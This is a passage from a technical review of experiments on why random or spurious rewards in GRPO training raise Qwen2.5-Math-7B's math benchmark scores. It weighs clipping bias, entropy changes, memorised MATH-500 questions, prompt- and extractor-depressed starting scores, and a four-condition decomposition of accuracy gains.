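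The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. On average, about one response in each batch of 1,024 earned a reward, so about 63 of the 64 questions produced no update. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing each response's advantage by its group's standard deviation. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, a single rewarded response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

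The improvement in this run is also hard to explain by clipping. Nearly three quarters of the batches would have contained at most one question with a reward. In such a batch, the weights have not changed before the update on that question, so its ratios are still 1 and clipping cannot affect them. Many optimisers do carry over momentum from earlier updates, which could change the weights slightly. The model still improved, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from something other than clipping.

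A more direct test is to remove clipping. Shao and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They deleted the clipping term from the training code.
- They enlarged each update to use all the responses in the batch, so that the model made only one update before writing new responses.
- They shrank the batch to the size of a single update, with the same effect.

None of the three methods reproduced the consistent gain or the increase in code within about 650 training steps. The average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, as the clipping account predicts.

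The three methods behaved differently. The wide variation between random seeds mentioned earlier came from the runs with the clipping term deleted. Runs with a changed batch size stayed within a narrow range, but they made only one eighth as many updates per step, for a total of 650. The clipped run made that many in its first 81 steps and had already improved considerably by then, so the smaller number of updates probably does not explain the whole difference. It could still explain why the runs with a changed batch size stayed within a narrower range.

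Shao and colleagues have become more confident in the clipping account. In June 2025 they called it a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they say they have shown that clipping bias can amplify a model's existing tendencies even when rewards carry no information. The evidence for a bias towards likely text is reasonably good. It is less certain that this bias caused most of the 21-point gain, because some runs without clipping also reached high accuracy.

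### How strong the effect of clipping can be

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment several times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same training questions and nearly the same settings. Contrary to the original findings, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping on and often rose with clipping off.

They also measured how often clipping happened. The upper limit affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They then compared two quantities for a response of L tokens. The raw term is what the objective would be without clipping:

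N = Σ R_t × A

The correction is the amount that upper clipping changes it, summed over the tokens whose ratio exceeds 1.2:

C = Σ (1.2 − R_t) × A

In Chen and colleagues' training settings, with responses of 4,096 tokens and a minimum token probability of one in a million, the average size of N is at least 17 times that of C. They conclude that clipping cannot provide a meaningful learning signal.

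The bound compares the sizes of the raw and clipping terms, but the dispute is about their averages, so the bound is less decisive than it seems. Under random rewards, the raw term's large effects point in different directions from one update to the next and mostly cancel, while clipping could have a small effect that always points the same way. A consistent effect accumulates in proportion to the number of updates, while random effects accumulate only in proportion to the square root of that number. A consistent effect one seventeenth the size of the random ones would therefore catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, updates, far fewer than the 2,400 in the main runs by Shao and colleagues.

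This calculation assumes the largest correction the bound allows, all in the same direction, so the true effect of clipping could be far smaller. But the bound alone does not rule out clipping as the explanation.

The repeated runs are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues tightened the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 and then to 0.1, with six runs at each of the tighter settings. If clipping caused the gain, tighter clipping might make it larger or more reliable. Some runs still failed to improve, and the successful ones ended at about 70% accuracy whatever the limit, though tighter clipping made them more alike. With groups of eight responses rather than 16, most runs improved, but they varied more.

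### Entropy and accuracy

Chen and colleagues do think clipping changes the model. They measure the change by entropy, which describes how spread out the model's choices are:

H = −Σ π(y) × log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of response y. With two possible responses, the entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9.

In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Random updates can raise entropy even though they have no preferred direction. For example, if a model has two possible responses and one has a probability of 0.90, equal and opposite updates might take that probability either down to about 0.85 or up to about 0.94. The drop adds more entropy than the rise removes, so entropy goes up on average. If the two responses start out equally likely, any change lowers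 entropy. Chen and colleagues calculate that random updates raise entropy on average when the more likely of two responses starts with a probability above 0.824.

To check whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B was concentrated enough for this to apply, they sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. For 358 of the questions, the calculation predicted that training without clipping would raise entropy, which matched what they saw in training.

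Shao and colleagues found that clipping raised the average probability of the model's tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that it lowered entropy. Both results mean that clipping makes the model's output distribution more concentrated, but the two groups disagree about whether this makes the model more accurate.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than the original training questions, accuracy fluctuated with little overall improvement, and in one run it got worse while entropy fell. Concentrating probability on the model's most likely responses helps when those responses are right, but on hard problems they may well be wrong.

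This fits part of the account by Shao and colleagues, who also say that strengthening a model's existing behaviors can hurt. But accuracy also rose in runs where the model became less concentrated, which does not fit the idea that the gain requires clipping.

### Stronger models and wrongly rewarded answers

Chen and colleagues also report gains in models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. One is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on responses from its R1 reasoning model. Under random rewards without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became extremely large and accuracy collapsed. With clipping, the model improved without collapsing. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, also made early gains when trained on AIME problems.

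These results weaken the claim that random rewards help only Qwen2.5-Math models. However, QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so the only example from another family is one Llama model. Chen and colleagues limited that model's responses to 8,192 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can score higher under such a limit by finishing more of its answers, without getting better at mathematics.

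To explain who benefits, they propose that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose n of the G responses to a question are correct. With a perfect checker, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the correct responses with a combined score of n × (1 − n/G). A coin toss rewards some wrong responses and denies rewards to some correct ones. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the difference between the perfect checker's combined score and the one the coin produces. For fair coins,

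average damage = n × (G − n) / G

variance of damage = n × (G − n) / (4G)

| Correct responses out of 16 | Score with a perfect checker | Average damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

Random rewards do less damage to a model that gets 14 of 16 responses right than to one that gets eight right, and the damage varies less. With 14 right, the coin flips can reward at most two wrong responses. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why training looked smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those that started near 50%. As they expected, the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also gained less.

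The formula explains the smoother training better than it explains the gains. The average damage always equals the full score that a perfect checker would have given, so the coin's average score for correct responses is zero at every level of ability. A strong model loses less only because a perfect checker had less to teach it. The formula is also symmetrical, giving a model with two correct responses the same damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that, for stronger models, wrongly rewarded answers make up a smaller share of the damage, but this still does not create an average push towards correct answers. (A later experiment with identical rollouts, which the section on OLMo checkpoints covers, also challenges their account.)

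### Random rewards as a test of the algorithm

Oertell and colleagues start from the same mathematics but use random rewards to test the training algorithms themselves. When rewards are random, every possible version of the model earns the same reward on average, so training has no better version to find. An algorithm that estimates the right direction without bias should therefore leave accuracy flat when averaged over many runs.

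They compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using problems from the MATH dataset. The two that follow the true gradient most closely are RLOO and REBEL. RLOO scores each of k responses against the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

REBEL takes pairs of responses and trains the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. The other two algorithms, GRPO and its predecessor Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), use clipping. GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

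RLOO and REBEL improved the model with ground-truth rewards but left its accuracy flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. Oertell and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful when drawing conclusions about reasoning from PPO and GRPO results.

Oertell and colleagues then ran a test without language, using a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from the rewards. They made both options equally good. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, did not come to favour either option, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start.

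The bandit result supports Shao and colleagues' claim about the direction of the bias, but it cannot show how much the bias matters in a language model, where clipping may affect only one token in a thousand. Dividing by the standard deviation is unlikely to be the cause, because the advantages from a random reward still average to zero afterward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes its updates larger. For a group of 16 answers, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0, RLOO gives advantages of about ±0.53, while GRPO gives ±1. The size of the updates could therefore partly explain why the GRPO runs moved while the RLOO runs stayed flat. One GRPO run rose and another fell, which chance alone would also produce, so this is weak evidence of a bias towards better or worse answers.

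### Differences between the experiments

All three groups used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but in different ways. The settings this table lists for Oertell and colleagues come from the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR and past AIME problems | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
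| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Clipping | 0.2 or none | 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 or none | In PPO and GRPO only |
| Repeated runs | Several seeds without clipping; one curve shown per reward probability | Six at each tighter clipping limit | At least two seeds for GRPO |
| Accuracy with clipping | Rose | Rose in some runs, not in others | Rose with one seed, fell with another |
| Accuracy without clipping | No consistent gain | Often rose | Flat with RLOO and REBEL |

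Oertell and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, well below the 4,096 the model can handle. Their lower learning rate makes updates smaller, and their smaller batches make updates noisier. Chen and colleagues say these differences prevent a direct comparison of the results.

The role of the prompt is less clear. Chen and colleagues say that they instructed the model to box its answer and that Shao and colleagues did not. But Shao and colleagues say they used Qwen's official prompt, which includes that instruction. The exact wording could still matter, because this model is very sensitive to its prompt and a lower starting score leaves more room for an easy gain.

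The groups may also have reused their batches differently, which would change how often clipping can take effect. Chen and colleagues say they matched every setting except the prompt. But in their mathematical analysis, they replace the several updates per batch with a single idealised update with the measured clipping rate. This makes the bound easier to calculate but leaves out how the effect builds up across updates.

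Gupta and Joshi cite further evidence that random rewards do not reliably improve models. In two studies, one on mathematics and one on programming, models learned nothing when errors made the reward unrelated to correctness. In a third study, where rewards were noisy but still informative, restoring clipping raised accuracy by about six points. Clipping may therefore help by keeping noisy training stable.

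### A steady push or a random walk

If random rewards steadily pushed the model toward better scores, most runs would improve and their average would keep rising. If they moved the model in a random walk, some runs would improve by luck, and scores would spread out over time while their average changed much less.

The clipped runs by Shao and colleagues look like the result of a steady push on the weights, while those by the other two groups look more like a random walk. A mixture of the two is also possible. A better prompt alone can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to almost 69%, and the successful runs by Chen and colleagues ended near 70%. A model that can improve so easily might do so through random changes to its weights. If it is less likely to lose good habits than to pick them up, many runs would end with high scores even though the average push on the weights was zero. Clipping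 could then help by limiting further changes once the model had improved, which would fit with accuracy staying high in the runs by Shao and colleagues.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train many copies of the model with random rewards, half with clipping and half without, keeping the prompt, the number of updates and their typical size the same. They would need to set the number of runs in advance and report all of them. If final scores had a standard deviation of ten points, they would need about 16 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two averages. One run took Shao and colleagues about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so all 32 would take about a month on the same hardware.

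A second experiment could measure the push more directly. Researchers would repeat the eight updates many times from the same weights and the same batch of responses, with new coin tosses each time, and average the resulting weight changes. With 100 repetitions, the random part would shrink to a tenth, while any systematic part would remain. They would apply the averaged change, have the model write new responses and repeat the process. If accuracy still rose by 20 points, random rewards would have a systematic effect, and repeating the experiment without clipping would show whether clipping was responsible. If accuracy hardly moved, while it rose and fell in ordinary runs, the gains would have come from the random walk.

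## Memorised test questions and understated starting scores

Much of the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 could be an artefact of the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the questions during pretraining, and its starting score of 49.4% may understate what it could already do. The explanations based on clipping, entropy and random drift do not account for either possibility.

### Completing a question from its first words

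MATH-500 is older than the Qwen2.5 models, and its problems and solutions are on public sites such as GitHub. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues at Fudan University looked for signs of contamination, meaning test questions or answers in a model's training data. They gave each model the first part of a question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

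One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. When prompted with only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, followed by a solution and the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

The table shows the results when the models received the first 60% of each question. LiveMathBench is a test from May 2025, and MinervaMath is an older set of 272 problems.

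| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest of question reproduced | Llama3.1-8B: rest of question reproduced | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama3.1-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

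Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 questions but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which appeared after its release. Even with only the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest 39.2% of the time. This is strong evidence that its training data contained the MATH-500 questions.

The evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also memorised the answers is weaker, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it in the ordinary way. Under the same settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 72.2% of the full questions. Llama3.1-8B's low rate of correct answers also means little, because it solves only 1.6% of the full questions. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. Cutting the questions to 60% lowered its accuracy from 43.6% to 15.0%, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

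Later training may hide memorised text from this test. Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the rest of the question for 43.6% of MATH-500, but Qwen3-14B, the version that Alibaba trained further, did so for only 7.4%.

### Training on freshly generated arithmetic

To rule out memorised questions, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Its building blocks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To create a problem with i steps, the program picks two shorter expressions whose steps add up to i − 1 and joins them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The resulting test, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems of each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

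45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.000365. A model will rarely get every decimal place right, so a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise would almost never pay out. Wu and colleagues therefore reward closeness. If the model's answer is a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Half the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the error relative to the size of the answer. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8600 loses the whole absolute half but almost none of the relative half, so it earns 0.499. An answer of 4293, half the correct value, earns 0.25.

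The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, then ran the same experiment with ten-step problems. The results depended heavily on the reward:

- With correct rewards, the model's score rose steadily and eventually passed the best score that the starting model had achieved in 16 attempts at each problem.
- With random rewards, training was unstable. The model gained little or nothing on five-step problems, and even the small gains faded on ten-step problems.
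- With inverted rewards, which pay more for worse answers, the model's performance quickly collapsed.

The same team had reproduced the familiar result on MATH-500, where random rewards clearly raised the model's accuracy. They conclude that these gains came from contamination rather than mathematical ability.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of contamination, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Long arithmetic leaves little choice of method, so there may be no better method for a random reward to strengthen. The researchers also changed the training questions along with the test questions. The score measures how close an answer is to the correct one, so a change in score does not directly show a change in the number of correct answers. New word problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a better comparison.

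Wu and colleagues also measured the word overlap between the model's responses before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. But the overlap on RandomCalculation could also be low because one different digit early in a long calculation changes many of the numbers after it.

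Contamination alone also cannot explain why random rewards would make a model recall more. To explain this, Wu and colleagues rely on the argument that clipping favours text that is already likely. They found that the numbers in the model's MATH-500 answers had consistently high probabilities, while a typical number in ten-step arithmetic had a probability of only about 0.5. They add that the model must first learn the answer format, which starts out unlikely. But clipping should hold down unlikely text, so their account does not explain how the model learns the format.

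### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the answers, it is puzzling that its score started low and rose when it was rewarded for wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* by comparing the model's internal workings before and after training with spurious rewards.

They began with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens,

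perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token))

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities: it is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 4 if every token gets 0.25. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on incorrect labels, which rewarded wrong answers, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers still fell. The perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose, so the model had become worse at predicting text in general. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, which has newer questions, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

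To find where this change occurred, Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, and checked how often the starting model then answered correctly. Signals from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, helped more than those from the attention blocks, which combine information across tokens. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

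One question, whose answer is 4, shows how a model could store an answer without giving it. The trained model answered 4 in one attempt and 3 in another. In the failed attempt, several late layers still pushed towards 4, but the earlier signal at layer 19 was weaker.

The researchers then restored the original weights of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 20. On the questions they had classed as leaked, the trained model's accuracy fell from 98% to 86% for MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% for MinervaMath. Restoring layers 21 and 22 had a smaller effect, and accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% throughout.

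These results locate part of the improvement but do not establish that it came from memory. Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right after. This would include questions it got right by reasoning better, repeating itself less or putting its answer in a box. The starting model also scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions in the layer test, which does not fit the definition unless it answered under different conditions.

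The researchers later added a more selective test, in which a detector at layer 19 flagged questions likely to trigger recall and they halved the activity of 50 neurons linked to recall on those questions. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions but none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or the 100 from LiveMathBench. Weakening the neurons made the model fail 19 of the 128 questions. This is good evidence that something specific to the older MATH-500 contributes to the gain. But the model still solved the other 109, so either memory is spread well beyond those neurons or most of the gain has another cause.

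A less circular test could use the method of Wu and colleagues to identify memorised questions before training. By their count, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 273 of the 500 questions. If random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers, they should raise scores mainly on those 273, after allowing for differences in difficulty.

### Gains without clear signs of contamination

MinervaMath is a problem for the contamination explanation. Yan and colleagues chose it because, along with MATH-500, it had the largest gains from spurious rewards. But Wu and colleagues found that even when they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 80% of each MinervaMath question, it reproduced the rest only 2.9% of the time, compared with 2.2% for Llama3.1-8B. The model might have learned the answers from differently worded versions of the questions, but MinervaMath lacks the most direct evidence of contamination on MATH-500,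 which is the model's ability to complete the questions.

Random rewards have also raised scores on synthetic problems, as the section on OLMo checkpoints describes. Chen and colleagues cite their gains on Llama and QwQ models as further evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. The Llama result is less decisive than the synthetic one because they still tested on MATH-500, and the Llama model had been trained on R1 responses, which may have included similar problems.

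In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and consider the question open. They see agreement on one practical point, that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### Starting scores that are too low

A starting score can be too low because of the prompt, as described earlier, or because the answer extractor misses correct answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared them with scores from Qwen's official releases or from Sober Reasoning, a standardised evaluation, and did not rerun the models themselves. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was much lower than the comparison score. In quite a few cases, even the model's score after reinforcement learning was below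 the comparison score for the starting model.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarises the likely causes of the understated starting scores paper by paper. Some researchers used too low a sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Others asked for answers in a format that the starting model handled badly, or gave it no solved examples when the official evaluation did.

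*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the seven papers, reports as its main result that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. But Shao and colleagues raised the same model's score to 60.4% without any training, by making it start each response with a sentence about using Python. The gain from training is about 13 points when measured from that score, instead of 38.

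Prompts matter just as much for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Spurious Rewards team made the Latin placeholder prompt described earlier with `\lipsum`, a LaTeX command that inserts dummy text. The model scored 19.4 points higher with this prompt than with Qwen's own. It also scored higher than with the prompts from two other research projects, including Sober Reasoning.

Easier answer extraction cannot account for most of the 19.4 points. Under the standard prompt, the model was right in 49.4% of all responses, or about 63% of those the scorer could read. Under the Latin prompt, it was right in about 82% of readable responses. Some of this difference could come from which responses were readable, but the Latin prompt probably made the answers better as well as easier to extract.

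The Latin text probably isn't special, since leaving text out works too. Chat models usually receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that wasn't specifically trained on such conversations. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. The standard prompt may therefore lower the score, and many changes to it may raise the score again.

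### One model's gain from different starting scores

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from a reported starting point of 49.4% to 70.8%, and ground-truth rewards raised it to 78.5%. Random rewards therefore appear to produce 74% of the gain that correct ones do.

The standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues used gives the starting model 64.3%. From there, the gains are

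70.8 − 64.3 = 6.5 points with random rewards

78.5 − 64.3 = 14.2 points with ground-truth rewards

Random rewards now deliver only 46% of the benefit. The calculation comes out differently again with other ways of testing the starting model.

| How the starting model was tested | Starting score | Gain with random rewards | Gain with ground-truth rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen prompt | 49.4% | +21.4 | +29.1 |
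| Prompt that made the most responses readable | 61.6% | +9.2 | +16.9 |
| Standardised evaluation | 64.3% | +6.5 | +14.2 |
| Latin placeholder prompt | 68.8% | +2.0 | +9.7 |
| No chat template | 72.2% | −1.4 | +6.3 |

Ground-truth rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points in every row, because comparing the two trained models cancels out the starting score. This difference is therefore more reliable than the size of either gain, or than the share of the ground-truth gain that random rewards achieve.

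The corrected gains are approximate, because they compare a starting model under one prompt with trained models under another. They are right if training had already overcome the prompt problem, so that the better prompt would add nothing to the trained models' scores. If it would add 15 points to those scores too, the original gains are right. Spurious Rewards reports that its findings hold across several prompts, which suggests that random rewards have a larger effect than the bottom rows of the table imply.

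But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 mostly rose after training to about the level the starting model reached without the template. They attribute much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the template. This supports the lower estimates.

Researchers can also overcorrect by trying many prompts on the test questions and keeping the best, which gives a score that is partly luck. Choosing the prompt on separate questions and then using it for every model would avoid this. Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual responses behind their scores, so that others can make the comparison themselves.

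### Scoring the same responses twice

The effect of the answer extractor is easier to isolate, because researchers can rescore the same responses. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored responses from published pairs of models, each consisting of a starting model and a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

In one example, before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered a science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, it gave the same answer but put the letter B in a box. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, such an extractor shows a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's extractor, which accepts clearly stated answers with or without a box, shows a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses.

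The difference between these gains is what Lyu calls the format gain:

format gain = 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points

format share = 20.8 / 30.6 = 68%

Lyu combined 46 comparisons of this kind, covering four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors from public code repositories and 4.0 points with the more lenient extractor. The format share of the gain was 82%, and it was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

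Since Lyu wrote the lenient extractor, it could have favoured the starting models. To check this, Lyu had other language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them, and they attributed 77% of the gain to format. These results are not corrections to published scores, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extractors to tests that the extractors' developers had not used them for. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from format.

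On MATH-500, the choice of extractor made almost no difference to scores, because both the starting and the trained models nearly always boxed their answer when they gave a readable one. Correct answers that the extractor missed are therefore unlikely to explain most of the random-reward gain on that test. A low starting score on MATH-500 seems to come mainly from how the prompt affects what the model writes, including whether it reaches an answer at all.

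### New tests and new model families

Contamination and a low starting score make different predictions for tests and models that researchers have not yet tried.

| Experiment | If memorised questions explain the gain | If a low starting score explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Qwen model, new test | Random rewards should not help | Random rewards may help under a bad prompt, but not beyond what a better prompt achieves |
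| New model family, old test | Random rewards should help only if the model has memorised the test | Random rewards should help only if the usual prompt or extractor gives the model too low a score |

The results on new tests mostly support the contamination explanation. On AIME 2025, spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by at most 4.5 points. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small improvement, and correct, incorrect and random rewards all improved performance on the same questions. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better, which fits an understated starting score. Both tests are hard and the starting scores are low, so there is little room for an easy gain of any kind.

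The effect of the chat template helps explain which models benefit from random rewards. In tests by Wu and colleagues, removing the template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.6 points, but raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 4.8 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's by 1.4. Random rewards greatly helped the first model, and neither of the others gained much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could still answer 31.8% of MATH-500 questions from their first 60%, so some memory of the test was not enough for random rewards to help when the starting score was already above 80%. Qwen2.5-7B does not fit the pattern, because removing the template raised its score by 27.6 points but random rewards did not clearly help it.

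The two explanations can both be true on MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer 20.2% of the time with the chat template and 53.6% without it. The template thus seems to suppress recall as well as ordinary problem solving, and training that overcomes its effect could restore both. A better prompt makes the comparison before and after training fairer, but the corrected starting score may still include memorised answers.

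The template also lowers scores on tests that show no sign of memorised questions, so it does more than suppress memorised answers. Averaged over 16 attempts, removing it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. Both tests are small, but the proportional gains are at least as large as on MATH-500.

Neither memorisation nor an understated starting score easily explains the improvement from correct rewards on RandomCalculation. The model could not have memorised those problems, and after training it scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. A bad prompt could explain this only if it had also lowered that best-of-16 score. Random rewards produced no such improvement on the same problems.

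## Dividing an accuracy gain among four training conditions

Ground-truth rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points on MATH-500, whatever the starting score. Majority-vote rewards, which use no answer key, beat random rewards by 5.7 points in the same experiments, so the full 7.7 points should not be credited to knowing the right answers. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that subtracting the random-reward score from the ground-truth score mixes two effects, and proposes separating them with four conditions: frozen (the starting model with no training), random, majority vote and ground truth.

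Gao calls the majority-vote condition "Spurious", but Shao and colleagues use that word only for random and incorrect-label rewards. They classify majority vote as a weak reward.

### Why the terms always add up

Let F, R, M and T be the accuracies under the frozen, random, majority-vote and ground-truth conditions. The total gain is

T − F = (R − F) + (M − R) + (T − M)

Gao calls the three terms on the right the null effect, elicitation and reward design. R and M each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The equation would hold for any four numbers, even the scores of four unrelated models, so it is no evidence that the terms measure what their names suggest.

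Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on MATH-500 after 300 steps serve only to illustrate the method. They come from Shao and colleagues' experiments, not Gao's.

null effect = 70.8 − 49.4 = 21.4

elicitation = 76.5 − 70.8 = 5.7

reward design = 78.5 − 76.5 = 2.0

total gain = 21.4 + 5.7 + 2.0 = 29.1

On this reading, using an answer key raised accuracy by only 2.0 points more than using the model's own majority answers. Subtracting the random-reward result from the ground-truth result would instead attribute 7.7 points to the answer key. Shao and colleagues fixed the majority labels before training, whereas Gao uses the most common answer in each group of responses, which can change during training.

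The names fit this example badly because random rewards made the model write code more often, which it could already do. The null effect here therefore includes much of what researchers usually call elicitation. Any error in the starting score also changes the null effect, but not the other two terms.

### When random rewards do harm

Gao also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model scored 50% before training, 48% after training with random rewards, 46% with majority-vote rewards and 52% with ground-truth rewards:

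2 = −2 − 2 + 6

Here the null effect is negative. Ground-truth training gained two points over the starting model but four over the random-reward copy, so random rewards left the model two points below where it started. If updating the model lowers its score by two points whatever the reward, then correct rewards added four points, and the gain over the starting model understates their effect by half.

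But if only the random-reward copy had that loss, the correct rewards added just two points. Both explanations fit the same four scores, so we cannot tell from the scores which is correct.

### The additivity condition

Most of Gao's results come from a simulator, not a language model. The simulator represents each problem by a single number, which Gao calls prior strength. This is the probability that the model's most common answer is correct. A majority-vote reward mostly reinforces right answers when prior strength is high and wrong answers when it is low. The table gives the results in percentage points.

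| Prior strength | Null effect | Elicitation | Reward design | Ground truth minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 | +19.3 |
| 0.35 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +34.8 | +29.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 | +28.7 |
| 0.65 | −0.2 | +17.1 | +4.8 | +21.8 |
| 0.80 | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 | +12.2 |

The accuracy gap between ground-truth and random rewards is almost the same at prior strengths of 0.35 and 0.50, but the reward design component is 14 points higher at 0.35. Two models can therefore have the same gap for different reasons.

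To apply a reward-design estimate from one model to another, researchers have to assume that the estimate does not depend on prior strength. Gao calls this assumption additivity and, before running the test, set a rule for rejecting it. Under this rule, if the estimated interaction between reward type and prior strength is at least 0.03 in either direction, a single estimate does not apply to other models, and researchers should report a range.

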